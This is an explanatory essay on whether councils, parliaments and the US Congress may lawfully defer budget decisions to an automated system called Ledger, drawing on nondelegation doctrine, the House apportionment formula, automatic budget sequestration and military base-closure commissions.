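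The results are perverse for algorithms, because a fully automated decision may be unlawful even if the responsible person chose every important feature of the system, while one that an official signs without understanding is probably lawful. Butler would prefer the law to protect the design choices, and finds a model in *Noon v Matthews*, a 2014 case about the Conservators of the River Cam. The High Court held that the Conservators had to set the policy on prosecuting unlawful punt operators themselves but could leave individual prosecutions to their river manager.

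Butler writes mainly about ministers and officials, but the criticism also applies to councillors who vote on Ledger's totals every March while its supplier decides how to weigh children's services against road repairs. Under the *Noon* approach, councillors would have to set those weights themselves. They still could not leave the rest to Ledger, because dividing money between services is almost entirely a matter of policy. Butler concedes that the boundary between policy and operations is unclear and doubts that judges will change the law without legislation.

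No English court appears to have decided whether a council that adopts an AI system's budget has fettered its discretion or acted under dictation. Lord Sales's *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025) discusses two early judicial reviews of automated government, one against the benefits ministry and the other against a police force. In the police case, *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not satisfied itself that its facial recognition software was free of unacceptable racial bias. Councils have the same duty, so members could not simply take the supplier's word that Ledger's cuts treat groups fairly. Cordingley expects the courts to work out the details of fettering case by case.

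### Congress, private delegates and machines

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. It may let others fill in details or apply a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle", which means a general policy and limits on the authority it grants. The courts accept very broad principles, and Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* lists "public interest" and "just and reasonable" among the standards they have upheld. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations to the president in 1935. Weldemariam's *U.S. Federal and State Nondelegation Doctrines in Comparative Perspective* (2026) reports that no federal statute has been struck down on this ground since.

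The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how much room Congress has to delegate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies for a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter it divides the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenues to find the percentage they must pay. Challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. The court held, six to three, that the statute already set a floor and a ceiling because it required the commission to collect what was "sufficient" for defined services and beneficiaries.

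A law setting federal spending at "whatever Ledger recommends" would fail this test because it contains no policy or limit. Congress would do better to list the programs Ledger must fund, the level of service each must provide and the borrowing Ledger may assume. The Constitution also forbids spending without an appropriation made by law. In a 2024 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court held that a standing law can meet this requirement if it identifies the source of the money and its purposes. Congress therefore doesn't have to vote every year, but it does have to choose the purposes.

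Deferring to Ledger would be open to a further objection if a company controlled it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers could agree hours and wages with miners' representatives and impose them on the rest of the industry. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private people with interests of their own were regulating their competitors. Four years later it approved a revised scheme in which coal producers only proposed prices, and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

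In the 2025 case, a private company prepared the projections used to set the telephone charge. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the company's role because the FCC appointed its board, reviewed its figures and could revise them. Under the FCC's rules, the published percentage counted as approved unless the commission changed it within 14 days, but the commission was still the final authority.

In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that federal agencies can use machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in data, without breaching the nondelegation doctrine. Such programs need an objective function, a mathematical statement of what to maximise. Coglianese and Lehr reason that if "the public interest" is intelligible enough for a court, a precise and measurable goal must be too. They add that the objection in *Carter Coal* does not apply when officials set the program's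 goal, because the program has no commercial interests of its own, and that officials can reject its output or "pull the plug".

Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm is legally a measuring instrument, like a thermometer that an official uses to decide how to store fish. They cite a case in which the FCC relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure radio markets when applying limits on station ownership. A federal appeals court found no improper delegation because Arbitron only measured the markets, leaving the decisions to the commission. Coglianese and Lehr extend this reasoning to a system that picks the best of several rules written by officials and immediately puts it into force, though they acknowledged in 2017 that no court had ruled on such a system.

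The argument is much weaker when the user is a legislature. An agency gets its goal from Congress and uses the algorithm to help pursue it. Congress has no superior to give it a goal, and writing a budget is mostly a matter of choosing one. If members write a full objective for Ledger, they have made the main decision, and the program is doing something like measurement. If they leave the objective to Ledger's designers, they have delegated the choice that the intelligible principle is supposed to preserve for Congress. Using a language model makes this problem worse. Its training has a mathematical objective, but that objective is to produce text and responses that score well, and members of Congress did not set it as a national spending policy.

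Stopping Ledger is also harder for Congress than for an agency. An agency head can reject an output with a signature, whereas repealing a Ledger statute requires both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The claim that a program has no interests still holds, but its supplier may have some, especially if Ledger recommends how much the government should spend on software. Will Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, is more sceptical of the whole approach. He observes that Australian public law normally assigns a statutory power to a human being who bears political and social responsibility for its use, and he doubts claims that programs can exercise such powers.

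Fixed formulas are much safer. Congress has long passed laws that take effect when someone establishes a fact, and in *Department of Commerce v. Montana* the Supreme Court upheld its choice of a formula for dividing House seats among the states. *Bowsher v. Synar* did strike down part of a scheme for automatic budget cuts, but because of who carried out the calculation. In each case Congress knew the rule when it voted, as it would if Ledger were a formula written into the statute.

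State courts are often stricter, particularly when a legislature adopts an outsider's future decisions. Pennsylvania's legislature told doctors to assess injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association. In *Protz* (2017), the state's supreme court held that this let the association change the law whenever it revised the guide. The legislature responded by naming one existing edition. On this reasoning, a state could enact the budget that Ledger has already produced, but could not promise to enact the next nine. Weldemariam adds that the Arkansas Supreme Court struck down a scheme in 2021 because it let private industry representatives exercise regulatory power.

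American city councils face similar limits. *Local Legislatures and Delegation* (2024) finds the doctrine "alive and well" in local government, where judges regularly forbid councils to delegate policymaking, even to the city's own executive. The Missouri Supreme Court, for example, barred the St. Louis council from leaving parking fees to a parking meter commission. A city that could not delegate parking fees to a public commission would struggle to defend delegating its whole budget to Ledger.

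### The individual member's vote

Many constitutions also protect members as individuals. Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law makes members of the Bundestag representatives of the whole people, "not bound by orders or instructions" and responsible only to their conscience. Lawyers call this the free mandate. If the Bundestag resolved to follow Ledger for ten years, each member could still vote against the budget Ledger recommended. A party could expel that member from its parliamentary group but could not take away the seat, and a member's written promise to obey Ledger would have no legal force. State laws give German municipal councillors similar protection.

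Article 27 of the French Constitution voids any binding instruction to a member of parliament and makes the right to vote personal. Members can give a proxy only in exceptional cases that a special statute allows, and nobody may hold more than one. A deputy who let a program cast the vote would therefore breach the article, but one who read its recommendation and then voted would not. But the Constitutional Council ruled in 1987 that irregular proxy votes invalidate a law only if a vote went against a member's actual opinion and the majority depended on that vote.

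The free mandate prevents others from enforcing a promise of obedience, including a candidate's pledge to do as a chatbot says. It does not require a member to think independently. If most of the Bundestag chose each year to vote for Ledger's budget without reading it, nobody could use Article 38 to make them examine it. British courts cannot examine MPs' motives, because the Bill of Rights 1689 bars them from questioning proceedings in Parliament. Of the members discussed here, English councillors have the least freedom to defer, because a court can ask whether they kept an open mind.

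### What Ledger's users may lawfully do

The table applies these rules to the ten-year plan. The entries for Congress are the least certain, because no federal court appears to have ruled on a legislature's use of an AI system.

| Grade of deference | English council | UK Parliament | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Lawful if members understand the main arguments and can choose another budget | Lawful | Lawful |
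| Follow or explain | Lawful if members will genuinely consider departing | Lawful, and a later majority can drop it | Lawful as a rule of either chamber, which can change it |
| Effective unless voted down | Unlawful for the budget | Lawful if an Act provides for it | Possible if a statute sets the policy and limits, but only a new law can stop the result |
| Automatic | Unlawful for the budget | Lawful if an Act provides for it, until Parliament repeals the Act | Probably lawful for a defined formula, and very doubtful for an open-ended budget |

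The council can bind itself no further than a follow-or-explain rule, and that rule needs careful drafting. Suppose that 31 of 60 councillors reject Ledger's budget but cannot agree on a statement of reasons. They still have to set a budget, normally by 11 March. The rule must not let Ledger's version take effect by default while they argue, because the 1992 Act requires the full council to make the decision. The council must also record how each member voted at the budget meeting, so residents can see who supported the closures.

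In Britain, many regulations already take effect unless either House of Parliament votes to annul them, usually within 40 days, and an Act could treat Ledger's figures the same way. Congress has less freedom because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The Court reasoned that an action with legal effect must pass both chambers and be presented to the president. If the president approved of Ledger's budget, members who disliked it might therefore need two-thirds of each chamber to stop it.

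The parliaments differ most under the automatic grade. In Britain, an Act that put Ledger's budgets into force for ten years would be valid, but any later majority could quickly repeal it. Germany's Basic Law requires parliament to set the budget by statute before the financial year begins. That rule and the 2011 judgment would almost certainly defeat the plan, even if a large majority had voted for it.

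## The formula that divides seats in the US House of Representatives

The US House of Representatives has 435 voting members, and after each census, held every ten years, a formula determines how many each state elects. Members do not vote on the result. Congress chose the formula in 1941 and has used it for every census from 1940 onward, although the result can eliminate a sitting member's district. The result also affects presidential elections, because a state's votes in the Electoral College equal its House seats plus two.

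### Why Congress stopped dividing the seats itself

The Constitution requires Congress to divide House seats among the states by population, with at least one for each state, but it sets no rule for handling fractions. After every census from 1790 to 1910, Congress passed an Act dividing the seats, and it usually avoided a fight by enlarging the House. *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (Napolio and Jenkins, 2023) describes a norm that the House should grow enough for no state to lose a seat. The House grew from 105 members after the first census to 435 after Arizona and New Mexico joined the Union in 1912.

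After the 1920 census, following the norm would have added 60 seats to a chamber already so crowded that members had given up their individual desks. The census also found more people in towns than in the countryside for the first time, so a new division would have taken power from rural areas. Some members disputed the count. Others wanted to cut the South's seats because southern states kept Black citizens from voting. Napolio and Jenkins analysed eight votes from the decade and found that party and self-interest shaped them. They think most members probably wanted a new division, but that no particular version had more support than keeping the existing one.

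Congress did not reapportion the House after the 1920 census, so seats were still based on the 1910 census throughout the 1920s. Twelve seats should have moved between states, and about 15% of the House's recorded votes in those years were close enough that moving them could have changed the result.

Congress finally passed *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (1929). It required the president to send Congress each state's population after a census, with the number of seats the state would receive under the method last used and under two named alternatives. If that Congress passed no apportionment law, the last-used method took effect by default, and the Clerk of the House sent each governor a certificate. Seats would now be redistributed even if Congress did nothing, whereas inaction had previously preserved the old distribution. The default still depended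 on the president, because it did not apply after a census if the statement reached Congress late.

The Act also kept the House at its existing size and dropped federal requirements on how states drew their districts. Napolio and Jenkins argue that giving state legislatures this freedom secured the compromise but moved the fight over representation into the states.

In 1941 Congress settled on a single method and removed the waiting stage, which made apportionment automatic. After the 1940 census, two leading methods had differed on one seat, which went to Republican-leaning Michigan under one and to Democratic Arkansas under the other. The Democratic majority chose the method that favoured Arkansas. The vote followed party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill. Members knew who would gain from the choice that year but could not know who would gain in 1951 or 2021.

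### How the formula works

The 1941 method is known as equal proportions, or Huntington–Hill, after the Harvard professor Edward Huntington and the Census Bureau statistician Joseph Hill. Each state starts with one seat. For every further seat, officials calculate a priority value for each state:

priority value = P / √(n(n+1))

Here P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it already holds. The state with the highest value gets the next seat. Its n then rises by one, which lowers its value, and the process repeats until no seats remain. The Census Bureau writes the divisor as √(n(n−1)) because it uses n for the seat a state is about to gain, but the calculation is the same.

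Suppose that three states share five seats.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 900,000 | 530,000 | 100,000 |
| Priority value for a second seat (P/√2) | 636,396 | 374,767 | 70,711 |
| Priority value for a third seat (P/√6) | 367,423 | 216,372 | 40,825 |

The guaranteed seats use up three of the five. State A takes the fourth with a value of 636,396. Its value then falls to 367,423, below State B's 374,767, so B takes the fifth. A and B end with two seats each, and the third state has one.

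The main alternative is the method Senator Daniel Webster proposed in 1832, which divides each population by n + ½ instead. State A again takes the fourth seat. For the fifth, A's quotient is 900,000 ÷ 2.5 = 360,000 and B's is 530,000 ÷ 1.5 = 353,333. This time State A takes the fifth seat too, and the division is 3, 1 and 1.

Both calculations are correct, and each is fairer by its own measure. A third method, named after the mathematician James Dean, uses a different measure.

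| Inequality between States A and B | With 2, 2 and 1 | With 3, 1 and 1 | Method that minimises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage by which the larger average district exceeds the smaller | 70% | 77% | Huntington–Hill |
| Difference in representatives per million people | 1.55 | 1.45 | Webster |
| Difference in people per representative | 185,000 | 230,000 | Dean |

Mathematics can rule out some methods. For much of the 19th century Congress used Alexander Hamilton's method, which rounds every state's share down and gives the spare seats to the states with the largest remainders. Buchanan and Zhen (2026), in *Congressional Apportionment*, recount that with the 1880 figures this method would have given Alabama eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300. Methods that divide every population by a common number and then round, including Webster's and Huntington–Hill, never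 take a seat from a state just because the House grows.

In the 1920s a committee of the National Academy of Sciences considered five workable methods and recommended Huntington–Hill. This method minimises percentage differences between states, whether measured in people per representative or representatives per person, and it ranked in the middle of the five in how much it favoured small states. These reasons are sensible, but they do not prove Webster's method wrong, and some scholars consider Webster's less biased. Congress had to make a political choice between methods before anyone could apply the formula mechanically.

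### New York's missing 89 people

The margin for the last House seat can be very small, as it was after the 2020 census. Wright works through the calculation by hand in *Demystifying Apportionment Computations for the US House of Representatives*. California received the 51st seat, Texas the 52nd, California the 53rd, and Minnesota the 435th and last. Minnesota's priority value for an eighth seat was about 762,998, while New York, which was next in line, had a priority value of about 762,994 for a 27th.

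New York therefore fell from 27 seats to 26, although its population had grown by about 800,000 in ten years. The Census Bureau's Kristin Koslap explained in New York NOW's *New York Will Lose a Seat in Congress by Just 89 People* that the state would have kept the seat with 89 more residents if every other state's count had stayed the same. A census of 20 million people is not accurate enough to measure such a small difference.

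Under Webster's method, New York would have kept its 27th seat without any extra residents. Buchanan and Zhen recalculated the 2020 results and found that Webster's method and Huntington–Hill agree for 46 states. Webster's would give New York and Ohio one more seat each, and Rhode Island and Montana one fewer each. The results differ because the methods round differently. Rhode Island's exact share of the House was 1.443 seats and Montana's was 1.426. Webster's method rounds up from 1.5, so each would get one seat. Huntington–Hill rounds up from √(1×2), or about 1.414, so each gets two, which leaves two fewer seats for larger states.

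### Montana's challenge

Montana had lost one of its two seats 30 years earlier, after the 1990 census. That left it with a single district of 803,655 people, when the national average was 572,466. Two districts of about 402,000 would each have been closer to the average. The state sued and asked for a different method, such as Dean's, which would have moved a seat from Washington state to Montana. A panel of three federal judges agreed with Montana, 2 to 1, that the 1941 Act was unconstitutional.

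In *Department of Commerce v. Montana* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Montana was right that Dean's method would have brought the two states' average districts closer to the national average in absolute terms, with a combined difference of 209,165 people instead of 260,550 under Huntington–Hill. But the percentage differences would have grown, from 40.4% to 42.5% for Montana and from 5.4% to 6.7% for Washington. The justices found that neither mathematics nor the Constitution settled which measure was better, so they accepted Congress's good-faith choice. But they rejected the government's argument that courts could not review it.

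Montana also complained that a formula and an automatic notice to the states reallocated seats without a vote in Congress on legislation. The lower court had suggested that Congress was obliged to make a new decision after each census. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, found no merit in this argument. He thought that a consistent procedure that avoids partisan controversy makes Congress's action more legitimate, as long as the rule remains "open to challenge or change at any time".

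### Who answers for the result

Anyone can check the result with a spreadsheet, since the method needs nothing harder than a square root. According to the Census Bureau's *How Apportionment is Calculated* (2021), several employees each wrote their own program for the 2020 calculation, using four kinds of software among them, and other staff compared the results. Buchanan and Zhen have also published code that anyone can run. An explanation of why the country uses this method instead of Webster's is harder to get. Congress has not had to give one since 1941, when it chose this method, probably in part because of the seat it gave Arkansas.

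Reversing the decision is legally simple. Congress can pass an ordinary Act to replace the formula, enlarge the House or set a different division of seats, and the 1941 Act does not require a special majority. A state that regained a seat mid-decade would have to redraw its districts, which is disruptive but possible. The House could not rerun the votes it had taken in the meantime.

The Census Bureau answers for the count and the arithmetic, but responsibility for the formula is much less clear. The members who chose it are no longer in office, and their successors can say that they never voted for it, though this is a weak excuse because they could repeal it. Still, New York's voters have no recorded vote to judge anyone by. They can remove only their own House members, who had every reason to want the seat, and not the members from Minnesota, Montana and Rhode Island who benefited from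 the formula.

Passing an apportionment Act every ten years would put members on record, but it would not solve this last problem. Members would also have to decide a matter in which they have a personal stake, which they failed to do for a decade after 1920. For this decision, it seems reasonable to give up a regular vote so that the seats are redistributed at all.

### Why the formula has lasted

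The difficulty of passing a law blocked reapportionment in the 1920s and now protects the formula. After the 2020 census, a bill to adopt Webster's method would have moved seats from Rhode Island and Montana to New York and Ohio, with no change for the other 46 states. Rhode Island and Montana could have strongly opposed the bill in the Senate, where they have as many votes as New York and Ohio.

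Members also cannot be sure that a new formula would keep helping their state after later censuses. Montana lost its second seat under the current formula after the 1990 census and regained it under the same formula after the 2020 census, when Webster's method would have left the state with one.

Parties have had other ways to compete for House seats, since states draw the district boundaries. Moving one boundary can change which party wins a seat, while changing the national formula moves a few seats between states, and parties can't be sure who will win them.

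The Supreme Court counted half a century of acceptance in the formula's favour. Its long survival is only modest evidence that it is the best formula, because it applies automatically unless Congress changes it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House of Representatives Apportionment Formula*, some statisticians have urged Congress to consider a change.

Congress has likewise stopped reviewing the size of the House. The average district had 572,466 people in 1990 and 761,169 in 2020. Napolio and Jenkins cite research that people in large constituencies have a lower opinion of their representatives, and other research that larger legislatures spend more wastefully. Congress used to weigh such arguments every ten years, when it had to pass an apportionment Act, but it no longer has to pass one.

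### The dispute over whom to count

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 would keep the formula but change the population figures used in it. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposed rule for the 2030 census published in September 2026, would exclude from the apportionment count anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder). In 2020 the Bureau counted foreign citizens living in the country at the place where they usually slept, whatever their legal status.

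The Bureau argues that a person's "usual residence", the test it has applied since 1790, includes an element of allegiance. It relies on a 1992 case in which the Supreme Court let it count federal employees posted abroad in their home states' populations. Critics reply that the Fourteenth Amendment requires a count of "the whole number of persons in each State". Their reading of the text is plainer, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

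It is uncertain which party would gain. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that excluding undocumented immigrants alone could have cost California, Florida and Texas a seat each and benefited Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. A New York Times analysis, summarised in Political Wire's *Trump’s Census Proposal Could Cut Seats From Red States* (2026), found that the broader exclusion might not help Republicans and could cost Texas a seat. On Pew's figures, changing who is counted would move three seats, one more than switching to Webster's method would have moved in 2020.

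Some members of Congress want to make the change by statute. The House passed a bill in 2024 to exclude all noncitizens, but it did not become law. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had proposed holding a new census, and redistricting based on it, before the 2026 midterm elections. No new census took place. In September 2026 Representative Andrew Clyde introduced the Make Apportionment Great Again Act. It would count only citizens, according to *'MAGA Act' could rip House seats from Dem states* (Elkind and Pinedo, 2026). It would also require a new division of seats before the 2028 election, according to Talking Points Memo's *The GOP's Bill to 'Rip House Seats From Dem States'* (2026).

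A vote on Clyde's bill would show where each member stood. The Bureau's rule doesn't need a vote, because Congress has delegated the conduct of the census to the Secretary of Commerce. An appointed official can therefore move House seats between states by changing an input to a formula that Congress made automatic. Many members have still taken a side voluntarily. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) counts 153 House Democrats who filed comments against the rule and 45 House Republicans who supported it, among nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed to it.

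The comment period closed on 2 November 2026. In *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, Marcum (2026) expects the government to adopt the rule largely as it stands. He doubts Congress could assemble the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and thinks the next administration is more likely than Congress or the courts to reverse the rule. Donald Trump's earlier attempt to exclude undocumented immigrants from the 2020 apportionment ended with a change of administration. The Supreme Court declined to decide whether he could do it, the pandemic delayed the figures until after he had left office, and President Joe Biden's administration dropped the plan.

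## Budget cuts and base closures that take effect unless the US Congress stops them

Congress has sometimes agreed in advance to accept results that few members would have voted for one at a time. In 1985 it set a timetable for ending the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts, calculated by formula, if it missed a target. From 1988 it let commissions choose military bases to close. In both cases, the cuts or closures went ahead unless Congress passed a law to stop them. Congress abandoned the deficit targets within five years, but every list of bases took effect.

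### How the deficit targets worked

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, about 5% of the country's economic output. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached a plan to a bill raising the legal limit on federal debt. Their plan, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the act left Congress and the president to negotiate what to cut or tax.

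Each August the directors of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) separately estimated the next year's deficit. They then averaged their figures. In most years, if the estimate exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, they calculated the cuts needed to remove the whole excess. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed their report and sent final figures to the president. The president then had to order exactly those cuts, a step known as sequestration. Congress had less than two months to avoid the order by passing savings of its own.

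Half of the cuts came from defence and half from other spending, and within each half every unprotected programme lost the same percentage. If the deficit target was $144 billion and the forecast was $164 billion, each half would have to lose $10 billion. With $200 billion of defence spending and $125 billion of other spending open to cuts, unprotected programmes would lose 5% in defence and 8% elsewhere. Exempting another $25 billion of non-defence spending would raise the cut for the remaining non-defence programmes to 10%.

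The actual exemptions were large and included Social Security pensions, food stamps and Medicaid, which covers health care for people on low incomes. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of an exempt programme had less reason to accept cuts to it in a compromise. A programme that Congress had already trimmed lost the same percentage as one that had grown. Because the officials fixed their economic assumptions in August, the government could meet a target by delaying payments or selling assets, without improving its finances for later years.

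The first cut, for 1986, was $11.7 billion. It took 4.9% from defence programmes and 4.3% from others. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) records that the government achieved the full saving.

### Why the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Congress could remove the Comptroller General for reasons as broad as "inefficiency". The majority held that Congress could not let an official it controlled carry out a law, and that the Comptroller General was in effect giving orders to the president.

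The Act's defenders replied that the job was "essentially ministerial and mechanical". The court disagreed, because the Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the Act to decide which calculations it required. Anyone could check the percentages, as they can check the formula for House seats, but the size of the cut depended on a forecast. By the same reasoning, having software produce the forecast would not settle who may control it. The court did not decide whether Congress had delegated too much power.

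Justice John Paul Stevens reached the same result for a different reason. He considered the Comptroller General an agent of Congress, and under the *Chadha* ruling Congress can make national policy only by passing a law. He quoted Woodrow Wilson's view that government must trust somebody with power, so that when things go wrong "it may be quite plain who should be punished".

Congress had expected a challenge and written a fallback into the Act. The two budget officials would send their report to a special joint committee, which had five days to turn it into a resolution. Both chambers would vote on the resolution without amending it, and the cuts would take effect only if it passed and the president signed it. Inaction would now prevent the cuts instead of allowing them. In July 1986, Congress voted under this procedure to reaffirm that year's cuts.

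### How the targets moved

In 1987 Congress restored the automatic budget cuts by having the director of the OMB, whom the president can dismiss, make the final calculation. This met the court's objection but removed the Comptroller General, whom the House had wanted as a check on the OMB's bias towards the president. The same law relaxed the deficit targets.

| Fiscal year | Maximum deficit set in 1985 | Maximum deficit set in 1987 |
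|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
| 1991 | Zero | $64 billion |
| 1992 | None set | $28 billion |
| 1993 | None set | Zero |

A later cut of $20 billion for 1988 began in October 1987, but a budget agreement replaced it two months later. Congress reduced a $16.1 billion cut for 1990 to less than $5 billion. Keith calculates that in the three years with automatic cuts, the actual deficit exceeded the target by an average of about $60 billion.

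The forecast deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion, more than twice the relaxed target. The formula required cuts of 34.7% in unprotected defence programmes and 31.6% in others. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 replaced the system.

Gramm later said that the aim had always been "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". By that standard the 1990 agreement was a success. The Heritage Foundation's Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, also credited the Act with slowing the growth of federal spending to 1.4% a year after inflation, from 4% in the early 1980s. That comparison does not show that the Act caused the slowdown, and Mitchell wrote before the autumn crisis. The threat may have brought the negotiators together, but it became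 less believable as the cuts grew, because neither party wanted to cut the armed forces or domestic services by a third.

### Pay-as-you-go rules and their waivers

The 1990 Act stopped penalising Congress for deficits that came from a recession or an old law. It capped the spending that Congress approves annually and introduced a pay-as-you-go rule, or PAYGO, for new laws on taxes and benefits. If those laws together increased the deficit, automatic cuts would follow. No PAYGO cuts ever took effect, and in December 2002 Congress set the remaining PAYGO balances to zero.

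Congress revived PAYGO in 2010, and it is still in force. The OMB spreads the estimated cost of each new law evenly over five years on one scorecard and over ten on another. A law costing $10 billion over five years and $40 billion over ten therefore adds $2 billion a year to the first scorecard and $4 billion a year to the second. If either scorecard shows a debit for the coming budget year when a session of Congress ends, the president has 14 days to order cuts in unprotected benefits and similar spending.

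No president has had to order such cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws between 2010 and 2025 that kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, and five that erased existing balances. These laws removed about $12 trillion from the five-year scorecard and $17 trillion from the ten-year one. Congress also moved the 2022 debits to 2023, then moved the 2023 and 2024 debits to 2025, and erased them in December 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

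The latest waiver was one of the largest. The OMB estimated that laws passed in 2025, mainly the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would add $4.4 trillion to deficits by 2035. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* puts the first-year debit at $529 billion, which would normally have led to cuts of up to $200 billion.

Republicans had passed that Act under a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation bills may not contain provisions that leave spending and revenue unchanged, so a waiver in the same bill could have required the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. Congress instead put the waiver in a government funding law in November 2025. Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute said in the Washington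 Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits*, "It had nothing to do with appropriations." The June 2026 scorecard from the Office of Management and Budget (2026) shows a balance of zero.

The 60-vote requirement still gives a Senate minority bargaining power. But the funding law also ended a government shutdown, so a member's vote for it is weak evidence of what that member thought of the waiver. Automatic cuts have occasionally taken effect under other rules. A 2011 law led to about $85 billion in cuts in 2013, and Congress then eased the law's spending limits in a series of two-year deals.

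### How Congress closed military bases

No major base closed between 1977 and 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures*. A 1977 law required long studies, which opponents could challenge in court, before any large closure. A closure also hurt one district badly while spreading the savings across all taxpayers, so members of Congress helped protect one another's bases. They also distrusted the Pentagon, and Representative Richard Armey said that administrations of both parties had used the threat of closures to win votes.

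In 1988 Congress let a 12-member commission appointed by the defence secretary choose which military bases to close. A 1990 Act created new commissions for 1991, 1993 and 1995, each with eight members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress authorised another round for 2005.

Under the 1990 Act, the Pentagon had to publish its criteria before proposing any closures. The criteria covered military value, the time needed for savings to exceed costs, and the effects on local economies and the environment. Congress could have rejected them but did not. For the 2005 round of closures, it wrote the criteria into law and made military value the main consideration.

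The defence secretary then applied the criteria and sent the commission a list of bases to close, while Congress's auditors examined the Pentagon's reasoning. The commission held public hearings and could add bases to the list or remove them. In 1991, for example, it kept Fort McClellan in Alabama open, but the 1995 commission chose to close it.

The president had two weeks to accept or reject the commission's whole list. If the president rejected it, the commission could revise it once, and if the president rejected the revised list, no bases closed that year. No president ever rejected a list. Once the president approved a list, Congress had 45 days, not counting long recesses, to pass a resolution rejecting all of it. Otherwise the Pentagon had to begin the closures within two years and finish within six.

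The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) describes rules that stopped committees from blocking such a resolution and limited debate to two hours. Any member could normally try to force a vote, but in 2005 the House allowed only its majority leader to do so. The president would probably have vetoed any resolution that passed, having just approved the list. Opponents would then have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, and they never won a majority in either.

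| Round | What the commission recommended | Vote on rejecting the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Closing or reorganising 145 bases | House: 43 for, 381 against |
| 1991 | Closing or reorganising 82 bases | House: 60 for, 364 against |
| 1993 | Closing 130 bases and reorganising 45 | Senate: 12 for, 83 against |
| 1995 | Closing 79 bases and reorganising 26 | House: 75 for, 343 against |
| 2005 | The most complex set of changes of any round | House: 85 for, 324 against |

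The Pentagon completed action on all 451 installations from the first four rounds on schedule in 2001, according to *Military Base Closures: Agreement on a 2005 Round*. In 1994, a business group had claimed that 26 of 67 major bases due to close had reopened or never closed. The Pentagon disputed the group's figures, but the navy had moved into Carswell, a former air force base in Texas.

The 2005 round damaged the process's reputation. Its set-up costs rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019) reports that the Pentagon had overestimated the savings by as much as 67%. The Pentagon says the five rounds together save $12 billion a year, but Tilghman (2025), in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, cites auditors who doubt that this figure is still valid.

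### What the courts could review

Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which was on the 1991 closure list. They alleged that the Pentagon had withheld information and that the commission had used improper criteria and held closed meetings with the navy. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that courts could not review these claims.

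The majority reasoned that the commission's report was only a recommendation, because no base could close until the president approved it. The president was not an "agency" under the law that lets people challenge agency decisions, and the 1990 Act did not limit his reasons for accepting a list. Four justices relied instead on the Act's structure. Justice David Souter wrote that Congress had chosen "to bind its hands from untying a package", and a court that removed one base would have undone the bargain behind the rest.

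The people of Philadelphia therefore had less legal protection than someone who received a false Robodebt demand. Justice Harry Blackmun thought that courts could still stop a president from adding a base to the list, or open a closed hearing if someone sued in time. But only politicians could act on serious flaws in the evidence. The auditors had reported in 1991 that the navy's records were too poor for them to assess its bases independently, and Congress let the list stand.

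### Using the design with an algorithm

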